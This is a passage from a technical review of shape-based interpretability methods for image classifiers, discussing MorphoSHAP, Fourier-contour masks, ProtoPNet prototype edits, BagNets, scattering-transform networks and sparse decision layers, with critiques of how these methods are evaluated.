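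The training also seems to affect more than local contours. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes that contain a hidden shape, such as a village whose buildings together form a cat. The network trained on the strongest schedule identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of the images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for a network trained on stylised pictures. Just before the output layer, its features also grouped the images by hidden shape, while those of the other two networks grouped them by scene. This is promising for interpretation because the groups correspond to something a person can name and the features feed directly into the logits, although the network still missed the shape in almost two thirds of the images.

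Lu and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for cue-conflict images to examine how the network makes its decisions. The maps of the network with developmental training spread over the object's shape, while those of the ordinary network highlighted small patches or scattered parts of the background. They also used a second attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels.

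The maps are consistent with the difference in shape bias, but they don't show that one network is easier to explain than the other. In a cue-conflict image, the texture usually covers the background as well as the object. If the ordinary network labels a cat "elephant" because of the elephant-skin texture, a faithful map should also highlight that texture in the background. Its scattered map may therefore be just as correct as the shape-trained network's tidier one, even if it is less plausible.

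Lu and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training and report that the adversarially trained networks' heat maps didn't show the same focus on shape. This is some evidence that robustness alone doesn't produce shape-focused maps. But the developmental schedule also made the network more robust. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. The result also depends on how strong the adversarial training was, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out robustness as the explanation.

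### Predicting what a shape-biased network will do

Even if a network's units aren't readable, knowing that it prefers shape might be enough for a person to predict its mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested their networks on many kinds of altered photographs, and the results show how well such predictions would work. The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet-50s on photographs that both had labelled correctly before they were altered.

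| Alteration | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tiles | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouette | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Pixelation | 71.1% | 83.8% |
| Fog | 64.5% | 3.7% |
| Low contrast | 61.5% | 3.4% |

Shuffling the tiles breaks up the shape and hurts the shape-biased network more than the other network, while removing shades and colours hurts it less. Both results could have been predicted from the two networks' shape-bias scores alone.

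The same person would probably have expected the shape-biased network to recognise silhouettes, but it got 78% of them wrong. Some of the silhouettes may be poor, since another network cut them out. The shape-biased network also almost always failed on images with fog, while the ordinary network was right nearly two thirds of the time. This failure is harder to explain, because fog often leaves an object's outline visible to people.

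A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences in brightness, and fog turns a strong outline into a faint one. If so, insensitivity to faint contrasts would explain this network's mistakes better than a preference for shape. A shape-bias score can't show this, because it is measured on images in which both cues are clearly visible.

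## Can an explanation name the shapes that a decision used?

An explanation can mention shapes even if the classifier computes no readable shape measurement and nobody trained it to prefer shape. A post-hoc method can divide a photograph into shapes, remove each one in turn, and measure how the output changes. The main difficulty is that removing a shape also removes the colour and texture inside it.

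### From brightness to a tree of shapes

The most developed method of this kind is MorphoSHAP, from Prabhakaran and colleagues. It finds shapes with the Tree of Shapes, a standard tool for analysing the structure of images. If u(p) is the brightness of a greyscale picture at pixel p, each threshold λ divides the picture into bright and dark pixels:

$$U_\lambda = \{p : u(p) \ge \lambda\}, \qquad L_\lambda = \{p : u(p) < \lambda\}$$

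The program takes every connected piece of either set, at every threshold, and fills its holes. Suppose a photograph shows a white clock with black hands on a grey wall. At a high threshold, the white pixels form a disc with a hole where the hands are, and filling the hole gives the whole disc. At a low threshold, the hands form a thin dark piece inside the disc. Any two of these shapes are either separate or nested, so they form a tree with the whole picture at its root.

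These shapes are regions of similar brightness, not necessarily objects. A white cat on a white sofa may not form its own shape, while each dark stripe on a zebra may form one. To limit the number of shapes, the program sorts them by area and discards any that overlap by more than 50% with those it has already kept.

### Size and geometry labels

MorphoSHAP gives every remaining shape a size and a geometric name. There are eight size bands, from less than 1% of the image to at least half of it. One version of the program chooses the name with fixed rules, in this order:

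1. If the shape is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide, call it "elongated".
2. If its circularity is above 0.82, call it a "circle".
3. Simplify the outline and count the corners. Three make a "triangle", four a "rectangle", and five or six a "polygon".
4. Call anything else "complex".

Anyone can check these rules, but they have some odd consequences. A regular pentagon has a circularity of 0.865 and a regular hexagon 0.907, so the program labels both "circle" before counting their corners.

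The other version uses a small neural network that names a shape from 24 measurements of its outline, including Hu's moments. Prabhakaran and colleagues trained it on more than 5,000 computer-drawn shapes and used it for their main experiments. It correctly named 99.6% of isolated drawn shapes, but only 77.9% of those the program extracted from pictures with several shapes. On photographs of German traffic signs, whose true shapes are known, the program found and correctly named 74.4% of the signs with the network and 57.0% with the rules. Even with the network, about a quarter of the signs therefore got no correct name, and this test did not cover whether a classifier used their shapes.

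### Dividing the output among the shapes

To measure how much each shape contributed, the program keeps the original pixels of a chosen set of shapes, S, and of any background outside all the shapes. It replaces the remaining pixels with mid-grey and runs the classifier on the altered picture. The resulting logit is v(S).

MorphoSHAP then divides the logit among the shapes with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine restoring the shapes one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the logit rises when shape i returns. The Shapley value is the average of those rises. For M shapes, it is

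$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq B\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where B is the set of all the shapes, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the shapes in S return before i.

Suppose a picture has two separate shapes, A and B. The logit is 1 with both of them grey, 3 with only A visible, 1.5 with only B visible and 4.5 with both visible. There are two possible orders:

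| Order | Rise from A | Rise from B |
|---|---|---|
| A returns, then B | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 |
| B returns, then A | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to 3.5, the difference between the logit with both shapes and the logit with neither. Removing one shape at a time from the full image would have given 3 and 1.5. These add up to 4.5, more than the actual difference, because each shape adds more to the logit when the other is visible.

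With 20 shapes there are more than a million sets to try, so the program samples up to 1,024 of them and estimates the values from those. It can then list each shape's contribution, for example +0.41 for an elongated shape that covers 30% to 40% of the image.

### Nested shapes share the credit

Many of the shapes lie inside others, and this affects their contributions. The program makes a pixel visible if it belongs to at least one of the chosen shapes. In the notation of the paper, the mask for a set S is the union of the masks of its members:

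$$m_S = \bigvee_{i \in S} m_i$$

If a small shape lies inside a large one that is already visible, adding the small one doesn't change the mask, the picture or the logit. The small shape therefore contributes nothing in any order where the large one is added first.

Suppose the clock face lies inside a larger rectangular region that also includes some of the wall. The logit is 1 when both regions are grey, 4 when only the face is visible, and 4.5 when the whole rectangle is visible, since that includes the face. Revealing the face adds 3 to the logit if the rectangle is still grey and 0 if it is already visible, so the face's Shapley value is 1.5. Revealing the rectangle adds 3.5 if the face is still grey and 0.5 if it is already visible, so the rectangle's value is 2.0. An explanation would therefore rank the rectangle above the face, although the wall inside the rectangle adds only 0.5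 to the logit for the face alone.

In general, the values of two nested shapes differ by

$$\phi_{\text{outer}} - \phi_{\text{inner}} = v(\text{outer}) - v(\text{inner})$$

If the strip of wall had no effect, the circle and the rectangle would get equal credit. The arithmetic is correct, because putting the rectangle back restores the clock. But a reader who saw "rectangle" among the main contributors would probably think that something rectangular had influenced the network.

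The program can also turn the contributions into a sentence, and this step can introduce another error. According to the supplement, the program adds up the contributions of all shapes with the same name but takes the size from the largest of them. Suppose an image has two elongated shapes. One covers 2% of the image and contributes +0.5, and the other covers 22% and contributes −0.1. The total is +0.4, so the sentence would describe a "large elongated structure" as supporting the class, although the large structure counted against it.

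### Scores against other methods

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP with a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt-Tiny on five datasets: ImageNet, Galaxy10 (galaxies), EuroSAT (satellite images), Waterbirds (birds whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier) and TissueMNIST (microscope images of tissue). The table compares MorphoSHAP's average deletion and insertion scores with the best score among ten alternatives in each column. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

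| Dataset | Deletion, MorphoSHAP | Deletion, best rival | Insertion, MorphoSHAP | Insertion, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.126 | 0.144 | 0.876 | 0.847 |
| Galaxy10 | 0.116 | 0.074 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| EuroSAT | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.885 | 0.683 |
| Waterbirds | 0.257 | 0.280 | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| TissueMNIST | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.820 | 0.552 |

MorphoSHAP wins seven of the ten comparisons. ShapBPT wins the other three. It also computes Shapley-type values, but for regions from a different kind of tree, and it doesn't name their shapes. One of MorphoSHAP's seven wins is doubtful. The summary gives integrated gradients a deletion score of 0.312 on Waterbirds, but the supplement lists 0.260, 0.143 and 0.269 for the three networks, which average 0.224. That score would beat MorphoSHAP's 0.257.

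The comparison also has a more basic problem, because according to the supplement, the test removes or restores whole shapes for MorphoSHAP but uses other units, such as pixels, for other methods. Suppose an object covers 40% of a picture, the probability of its class falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as it disappears, and a shape-based and a pixel-based explanation both rank it first. If the object is one of the picture's five shapes, it disappears in the first of five steps, and the deletion score is 0.18. If the pixel method removes the object gradually over the first 40% of the pixels, the score is 0.26. Lower scores are better, so the shape-based explanation does better here only because its units are larger.

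In tests on 200 images from ImageNet and EuroSAT, MorphoSHAP's scores depended heavily on how it divided the picture. Changing the number and spacing of the size bands moved its insertion score between 0.737 and 0.898 and its deletion score between 0.194 and 0.455. Replacing the grey fill with black raised the deletion score from 0.244 to 0.337. Even the lower score is about twice the main results for those two datasets, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of pixels at each step for every method and use a fill that no method had used to compute its explanation.

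### Naming the object is not predicting the model

Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran a study in which 43 people each judged 20 images from a set of 150 ImageNet photographs from 150 classes. For each image, participants saw a heat map from one of four methods next to the photograph with everything hidden except the most important region. The visible region was the same size for all methods. Participants then chose the object from four class names or answered "not sure".

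People named the object correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, which divides the image along straight horizontal and vertical lines. The methods differed significantly overall in accuracy. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median decision time, at 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

The paper calls this task forward simulation, but participants predicted the object rather than the model's output. If a mask shows a cat's face, almost anyone will answer "cat", whether the network relied on the face or the carpet, or misclassified the picture. Colin and colleagues, by contrast, asked people to predict the network's answers on new images, including its mistakes.

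In another task, participants saw the original photograph with its correct label and all four heat maps, and chose the one or two they thought gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the choices, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. This is good evidence that people like MorphoSHAP's maps, but not that the maps are faithful, because participants could not find out what the network had used and were told to look for maps that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad.

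Both tasks used heat maps and masked pictures, and neither tested the shape names, which are the main advantage that Prabhakaran and colleagues claim over other methods. A study could test the names by showing people a list such as "small circle, +0.4" for each of several pictures and asking them to predict the network's answer when the circle becomes a square.

### The surface inside the mask

The most serious objection is that the program names a shape from the mask's outline but measures its contribution by hiding and restoring the pixels inside the mask, including their colours and textures. The measurement therefore doesn't show that the contribution comes from the outline.

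In the example of the striped circle, the circle would have a contribution of +2 whether the model used only stripes or only outlines. MorphoSHAP would describe both decisions as supported by a circle, which would be right only for the model that used outlines. Similarly, the contribution of an "elongated structure" may come from the pattern of the scales in a picture of a snake, or from the colour of the water in a satellite picture of a river.

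Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective when predictions rely mainly on fine textures instead of well-defined shapes. This understates the problem, because the method doesn't indicate when a prediction relies on texture. It still finds a region, names its outline and reports a contribution, and the explanation looks as convincing as a correct one. This may happen often, because standard convolutional networks strongly favor texture over shape in cue-conflict images.

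The same weakness affects claims about whole classes. Prabhakaran and colleagues count which shape names contribute most in each class and conclude that this reveals "the underlying geometric priors learned by the neural network". In river pictures, the top shape was elongated 50% of the time. But a satellite picture of a river usually contains a long region, whether or not the network uses it. Learning about the network requires comparing the 50% with the share of elongated shapes among all the shapes in those pictures, which the paper doesn't give.

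Some of the class results are also inconsistent. The supplement's text reports that rectangles were the leading shape for 46.2% of street signs and 34.3% of wall clocks, but its table gives 10% and 26%. In the table, complex shapes lead for street signs and circles for wall clocks. The table fits what people expect of a clock much better, but this doesn't show which figures are correct.

### Fitting an outline to the evidence

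MorphoSHAP can only choose from shapes that the brightness of the picture provides. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, let a program draw the outline itself. A Fourier descriptor turns an outline into numbers, and they reverse the process by starting with numbers and adjusting them until the outline encloses the evidence:

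$$F(t) = \sum_{k=-K}^{K} c_k\, e^{ikt}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 2\pi$$

The point F(t) travels once around the outline as t grows from 0 to 2π. A larger K allows finer detail. To turn the outline into a mask, the program computes how many times the outline winds around each pixel. For a simple outline, this number is 1 for pixels inside and 0 for pixels outside. The program uses a smooth approximation of this number, so it can calculate how a small change in any $c_k$ would affect the mask and, through the mask, the classifier's output.

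The program starts with a large mask and sets every pixel outside it to black. It then changes the numbers step by step to reduce

$$-\log p_y(x \odot m) \;+\; \lambda\,\bar m$$

plus a penalty on jagged outlines. Here x is the photograph, m is the mask, $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class y for the masked photograph, and $\bar m$ is the share of the image that stays visible. Multiplying x by m pixel by pixel blacks out the rest. With λ = 1, a mask that keeps 54% of the picture at a probability of 0.95 scores 0.59. One that keeps 4% at a probability of 0.80 scores 0.26, so the program prefers it despite the lower confidence.

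In a photograph of a tennis racket, the visible share of the image fell from 54.03% after 50 steps to 3.95% after 1,200, and a ResNet-50 still classified it as "racket". For a candle, the 1.68% of the image covering the flame and wick was enough. These regions have sharp edges and are much smaller than the blobs in Grad-CAM's maps of the same images.

The racket result shows that a small region can be sufficient for the label, but not that the network depended on this region in the full photograph, where other regions might have been sufficient too. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest region whose removal changes the label. Covering 26.17% of a picture of a great white shark, mainly the teeth and the dorsal fin, changed the label to "hammerhead". Covering a boxer dog's face, 11.49% of its picture, changed the label to "basenji".

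The outline of such a region reveals little about what shape the network responds to. Wang and colleagues found that the region needed to cover 18.78% of a picture of a tench with K = 1, which allows only an ellipse, but 4.21% with K = 8. The photograph and the network were the same, so the difference came entirely from the outlines the program could draw.

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) shows this dependence more clearly with a closely related method. It describes the outline by its distance from a movable centre in every direction, which rules out holes and deep hollows, and a penalty discourages fine detail. The paper reports that the method tends to produce rounded, compact shapes and doesn't capture elongated objects well, even with several outlines. If it draws an oval around a snake's head, the oval may reflect the method's bias towards rounded shapes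 more than the shape the network used. The paper's measure of faithfulness, a correlation between the marked regions and the drop in the prediction, was also close to zero. For a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures, it was 0.050, with a confidence interval from −0.022 to 0.122.

### Evidence from the mask's own edge

A fitted mask also adds an outline that was not in the photograph. If the mask leaves a racket-shaped part of the racket picture visible, the network may recognise that outline as well as the strings inside it.

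Other experiments by Wang and colleagues show that an outline alone can be enough for a network to give the intended label. They fitted outlines to a class without using any photograph, so the input was only a plain shape on a black background. With K = 10, the shape for "tench" looked like a fish to people. With K = 25, the shape for "golden retriever" was more abstract, but a ResNet-50 gave that class a probability of 81.52%. They repeated this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and seven networks. With more than 20 Fourier terms, most of the networks gave the intended label for over 96% of the classes, and the least successful did so for about 90%.

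These tests show that outlines can influence the label, but not that networks identify ordinary photographs by outline. The program searched for outlines that produce a high score, and such a search can exploit a quirk of the network that no real object would trigger. Another test showed that outlines can also influence a program that detects people. White patches shaped like a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle or a star left its confidence above 93%, while a patch of similar area with a fitted outline reduced it to 15.9%.

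Wang and colleagues recognise this risk in their explanations. Their detailed masks sometimes grew thin tails into the background, which they attribute partly to the network responding to the shape of the mask itself. They recommend K = 6 as a compromise, but their own example shows tails at both K = 6 and K = 8. The risk also applies when the program covers a region, because it can give the black hole whatever outline best produces a wrong label. The hole in the shark picture may have removed evidence for one shark, added evidence for another, or both.

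Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how a mask's outline affects a ResNet-50. They covered the main object exactly and counted how often the network still gave the right label. Then they cut the mask into quarters and moved each one to the opposite corner, which covered the same area with a meaningless outline. Because moving the mask also uncovers parts of the object, they compared black and grey masks with their own method, layer masking, which keeps the covered pixels out of the calculations in every layer.

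Covering sunglasses or an obelisk with a black or grey mask reduced the network's accuracy much less than layer masking did. The network could still use the sunglasses-shaped hole as evidence for sunglasses. The colour of the hole can matter too, since the network often mistook a blacked-out prairie grouse for a black grouse.

The pattern of a mask can reverse the result of a faithfulness test. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed small square patches, either in random order or most important first, and averaged the network's accuracy as the patches were removed. With grey patches, the average was 0.240 for random removal and 0.374 for removing the important patches first, so the important patches seemed to matter less than random ones. Random removal leaves scattered squares that look like a maze or a crossword, which are both ImageNet classes. With layer masking, the averages were 0.577 and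 0.484, which is the expected order. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes how the mask's pattern can similarly leak information in tests that retrain the network.

A simple control could detect such leaks in a fitted explanation. After finding the mask for the racket, a researcher could fill it with a flat colour or part of an unrelated photograph and run the network again. If the probability of "racket" stayed well above its usual level, the outline would be supplying some of the evidence. Wang and colleagues don't report this control for their masked photographs. Karimzadeh and colleagues blur the surroundings instead of blacking them out, which softens the contrast at the edge but doesn't show how much the outline still influences the network.

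### Changing the property that the explanation names

One can change only a region's shape or only its texture instead of hiding the region. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to ProtoPNet, a network that classifies pictures by comparing them with learned examples.

ProtoPNet processes a picture with ordinary convolutional layers, which produce a 7 × 7 grid with a list of numbers in each cell. It compares these lists with stored ones called prototypes, each of which comes from a patch of a training picture. If the closest cell is at distance d from a prototype, their similarity is

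$$g = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the products to get the score of each class. It can then show the user which patch of the new picture resembled which patch of a training picture.

This makes the decision look easy to follow, but the user still doesn't know in what respect the patches are alike. A patch with a white pelican's beak and neck could match because of the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. Nauta and colleagues made five altered versions of each picture to find out:

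- To change hue, they shifted all the colours.
- To change shape, they bent the picture along a wave in both directions.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that removes fine detail.
- To weaken contrast, they blended the picture with its average grey level.
- To weaken saturation, they blended it with its greyscale version.

The importance of a property is how much the similarity at the same place in the picture falls when that property is changed. Suppose a patch is at distance 0.1 from a prototype, which gives a similarity of log 11, or 2.40. If bending the picture increases the distance to 0.5, the similarity falls to 1.10, and the importance of shape is 1.30. If changing the hue increases the distance only to 0.12, the importance of hue is 0.16. This match depends much more on shape than on hue, at least for changes of this size.

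Averaging these differences over all the training pictures gives a general description of the prototype. Pictures that resemble the prototype more count more in the average, because changing the colour of a picture without a beak reveals little about a prototype for beaks.

Nauta and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on pictures of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species, and it reached 78.3% accuracy. In the test, hue was the most important property of a prototype that showed a webbed foot, although a person might easily assume it was shape. The closest matches among other species had red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue mattered little for it. Its closest matches had light and dark stripes around the eye, and some of those eyes were black.

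These examples show the advantage of changing colour and shape separately, as Nauta and colleagues did, over naming the outline of a mask. MorphoSHAP might have labelled the foot "triangle" and attributed the effect of its colour to its shape. Nauta and colleagues measured the two effects separately, so their results could show that the obvious interpretation was wrong. The results also translate directly into changes in the class score, because ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarities. A drop of 1.30 in a similarity with a weight of 1 lowers the class score by 1.30.

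### When one edit changes two properties

Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that removing texture may slightly alter shape. A filter that smooths feathers can also blur the edge of a thin beak, and the resulting drop in similarity is then attributed to texture. Bending a picture also bends the stripes inside an object, so some of the importance attributed to shape may be due to the pattern. Lowering the contrast weakens both outlines and textures.

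The edits also need comparable strengths. Nauta and colleagues tuned them so that each moved the network's internal description of the training pictures by the same average distance. This makes the five scores for one prototype easier to compare, but it hides any overall bias in the network towards shape or another feature. If the network barely responded to hue, the researchers would have had to change the hue much more to reach the same distance, and hue could then look as important as shape. The scores can still show that one prototype depends more on hue than another does.

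The evidence for the scores themselves is fairly thin. Nauta and colleagues selected the examples with the feet and the eye, and nobody knows the correct answer for most of the 2,000 prototypes. They also claim the scores are stable because the scores don't differ significantly between training and test pictures. But they support this with extremely small p-values, which would normally mean that the scores do differ.

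The network in *LucidPPN* (2024) processes colour separately from other visual information, so it can report how much each contributes to a match. However, it processes shape and texture together, so its explanations would not distinguish a beak's outline from its surface.

Edits of this kind could also test MorphoSHAP's labels. Suppose an elongated region in a picture of a snake contributes +0.41. A researcher could make one version that keeps the region's outline but replaces the scales with another animal's texture, and a second that keeps the scales but bends the region into a ring, then recompute the contribution for each version. If the contribution remained with the new texture but not with the bend, "elongated structure" would be a reasonable explanation. If it remained with the bend but not with the new texture, the label would be wrong, although the region was right. If it disappeared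 in both versions, the network might need the outline and the scales together, or it might just be reacting to the editing. Repeating both edits on a region that contributes little would help distinguish these two possibilities.

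## Can a classifier be easy to inspect without using global shape?

An explanation can mark the right region of an image but give the wrong reason why it mattered, for example by naming the region's outline when the network responded to its colour. Some researchers don't name shapes at all and instead simplify how the classifier combines its evidence. If the output is a plain sum, anyone can see what each term contributed, whether the terms measure outlines, textures or something that has no name. These classifiers show how much of the benefit claimed for shape is available without it.

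### Adding up small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, a family of networks that ignore how an object's parts are arranged. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so each position in the last feature maps depends on only a small square of the image.

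1. The network turns each patch of q × q pixels into 2,048 numbers, where q is 9, 17 or 33. The patches overlap.
2. A linear classifier turns those numbers into a score for every class.
3. The network averages each class's scores over all N patches, which gives the logit:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^c$$

BagNets average the scores of their patches, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 picture, and one of 17 × 17 covers about 0.6%. In 2019, BagNets still ranked the right ImageNet label in their top five for 87.6% of pictures with the larger patches and 80.5% with the smaller ones. The lower figure matched AlexNet, while an ordinary ResNet-50 of that period reached about 93%. BagNets were also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 pictures a second compared with 570.

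Suppose a picture has only three patches, with these scores:

| Patch | "Cat" | "Dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Fur | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Carpet | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The network predicts "cat" because the "cat" logit, 3, is higher than the "dog" logit, 2. The ear contributed 6/3 = 2 to the "cat" logit, and without its five-point lead for "cat" over "dog", the prediction would have been "dog". The patch contributions add up exactly to the logits, so the attribution is faithful by construction and doesn't require greying out parts of the image.

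The logits of a standard ResNet and of Deep Geometric Moments are also averages over cells, but each of those cells can depend on pixels far outside its own square. In a BagNet, a high score for the ear patch can't come from the tail, so the effects of changes to separate parts of the picture add up. If an edit to the ear lowers the logit by 2 and one to the tail lowers it by 1, both together lower it by 3, provided the edits are more than q pixels apart.

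### What the patch scores reveal

Brendel and Bethge looked for the highest-scoring patches for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training pictures hold the fish up. Text counted as evidence for "book jacket", even on T-shirts and websites. In one picture of a cleaver, the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like a green apple, and the network classified the picture as "Granny Smith".

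Finding such mistakes is one of the main reasons to inspect a classifier, and none of these explanations relied on an object's overall shape. A person still had to look at the patches and recognise the fingers or lettering, because a heat map alone would not have labelled them.

The network that scores the patches remains opaque. It has dozens of layers, and the sum doesn't show why the ear patch scored 6. The reason could be the curve of the ear's edge or the colour of its fur. Brendel and Bethge therefore use "interpretability" only for the way the network combines evidence from patches.

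BagNets can still use some shape, since a patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye or a beak. Brendel and Bethge found most of the evidence around the shapes of objects. But the design prevents BagNets from using the whole outline or how distant parts fit together. They are therefore a good test of whether inspection requires global shape, but they don't show that local shape is unnecessary.

An exact explanation can also be very long because every patch contributes, but thresholding the scores may shorten it. Brendel and Bethge replaced each score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so that each logit depended only on how many patches exceeded the threshold for that class. With a suitable threshold, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. A reader can follow "40 patches for cat and 25 for dog" more easily than hundreds of decimals, but still has to find out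 what the 40 patches have in common.

BagNets show their evidence so clearly that they might also help explain other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares of each picture that a heat map ranked highest, then ran an ordinary ResNet-50 on the masked pictures. The average probability of its leading class was lower with a BagNet's map (0.263) than with the best of four standard attribution methods (0.379), even though those methods had access to the ResNet-50 and the BagNet did not. The two networks evidently respond to many of the same places. But the evidence in a BagNet's map adds up exactly only to the BagNet's own score, so the map still needs testing as an explanation of the ResNet-50.

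### A network that starts as a texture algorithm

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) tried to make a texture classifier's layers before the final sum readable as well. They set the weights of a convolutional network so that it carried out a known algorithm exactly, then trained it while limiting how far the weights could move.

The algorithm is the scattering transform, which measures how strongly patterns of different widths and directions occur in a picture.

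1. Slide a wavelet across the picture. A wavelet is a small ripple with a particular width and direction, and its response is large where the picture has similar ripples.
2. Keep only the size of each response. This gives a map of how strong the ripples are in each place, without the exact positions of their peaks.
3. Slide a wider wavelet across that map and keep the size again. This measures how the strength of the fine ripples varies over the surface.
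4. Average the result over a large region.

With $\star$ for sliding a filter over a picture x, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ for the two wavelets and $\phi$ for the averaging filter, one of these measurements is

$$S = \big|\,|x \star \psi_1| \star \psi_2\,\big| \star \phi$$

Suppose two fabrics have fine vertical threads. Thread strength across the first fabric is 2, 2, 2, 2. The second has bands of threads, with strengths 4, 0, 4, 0. Both average 2, so steps 1 and 2 can't distinguish them. If the wider wavelet takes half the difference between neighbouring values, its responses have size 0 on the first fabric and 2 on the second. The algorithm can then distinguish the fabrics by their banding, which a person can describe, without using an outline.

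Real textures don't fit the algorithm perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues first train a linear classifier on the measurements and then train all the weights together. An optional penalty grows as the weights move away from their starting values.

To see whether the trained filters were still wavelets, they found the closest true wavelet to each one and compared its direction, frequency and width with those of the original wavelet. These properties hardly changed on any of the four datasets with the strong penalty, but shifted considerably on three without it. Filters that started from random weights and moved equally far were much less like wavelets.

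This is better evidence than most claims of built-in interpretability have, because it concerns the trained weights as well as the design. But it doesn't cover everything training can change. The original algorithm processes each channel separately, while the trained network may mix neighbouring channels. A measurement of "fine vertical threads in wide bands" could then come to include some horizontal threads, even if every filter still looked like a wavelet.

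### A guarantee about errors, not about meaning

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the network can do on new pictures than on its training pictures. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network whose weights lie within a distance R of the starting weights satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + 4\sqrt{\frac{R^2\, h \ln(4dh)/\tau^2 + \ln(6M/\delta)}{M-1}}$$

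Here M is the number of training pictures, d is the number of weight matrices and h is their largest dimension. In the training error, a picture counts as wrong unless the right class leads by more than a margin γ. The proof also requires that changing the weights by up to τ never changes an output by as much as γ/4. If we ignore the second term under the root, halving R helps about as much as collecting four times as many pictures.

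The guarantee does not establish whether anyone can understand the network. It requires a starting point chosen without the training data, and both random weights and a wavelet algorithm can meet that condition. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to justify keeping R small but don't calculate the limit for their trained networks.

In the experiments, networks that moved less tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The table shows test accuracy for networks trained on all the training data. ScatNet B.A. is an earlier network that keeps its wavelets fixed and learns how to combine their outputs.

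| Dataset | Fixed algorithm | Trained, no penalty | Trained, strong penalty | Random start | ScatNet B.A. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 35.4% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 34.1% | 21.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.1% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| MINC-2500 (materials) | 40.6% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 69.6% |
| SuroTex (textures) | 94.6% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

Starting from the readable algorithm helped most when there were few training examples. With eight or nine images per class on EuroSAT, the network that started from the algorithm reached 64.8% without the penalty, compared with 45.4% from a random start and 27.8% for the fixed algorithm.

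The strong penalty, which kept the model close to the algorithm, lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 7.2 points. The loss was largest on MINC-2500, whose pictures least resemble a uniform texture. ScatNet B.A. was far more accurate there. Its wavelets are fixed, so it would look perfectly interpretable by the filter checks, but a person would still have to understand how it combines hundreds of channels. Readable filters are therefore not enough to make a classifier easy to inspect if the path from them to the label is complicated.

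### Five features per class

Another way to simplify that path is to use fewer features. The last layer of a ResNet-50 computes each logit from 2,048 features, too many for a person to follow. The SLDD-Model ("sparse low-dimensional decision"), introduced in *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), uses 50 in total and about five for each class.

They first train an ordinary network with an extra objective that encourages its features to respond to different places in the picture. A selection procedure then picks 50 features and fits a final layer in which most weights are zero. Finally, they freeze that layer and retrain the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to it. These are the accuracies with a ResNet-50:

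| Dataset | Ordinary network, 2,048 features | SLDD-Model, 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 (birds) | 86.6% | 84.0% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| NABirds | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 72.8% |

On the first four datasets, the SLDD-Model kept 97% to 100% of the ordinary network's accuracy. On ImageNet it kept about 96%, but only after retraining. Before retraining, the same 50 features gave 44.8%, so the features that work with a short explanation are quite different from those the network had learned without that constraint.

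A person can now read a decision as a sum of about five terms, but still has to work out what each term means. The bird dataset helps here because people have labelled its pictures with attributes such as "red wing". For each feature and attribute, Norrenbrock and colleagues computed how much higher the feature is, on average, when the attribute is present:

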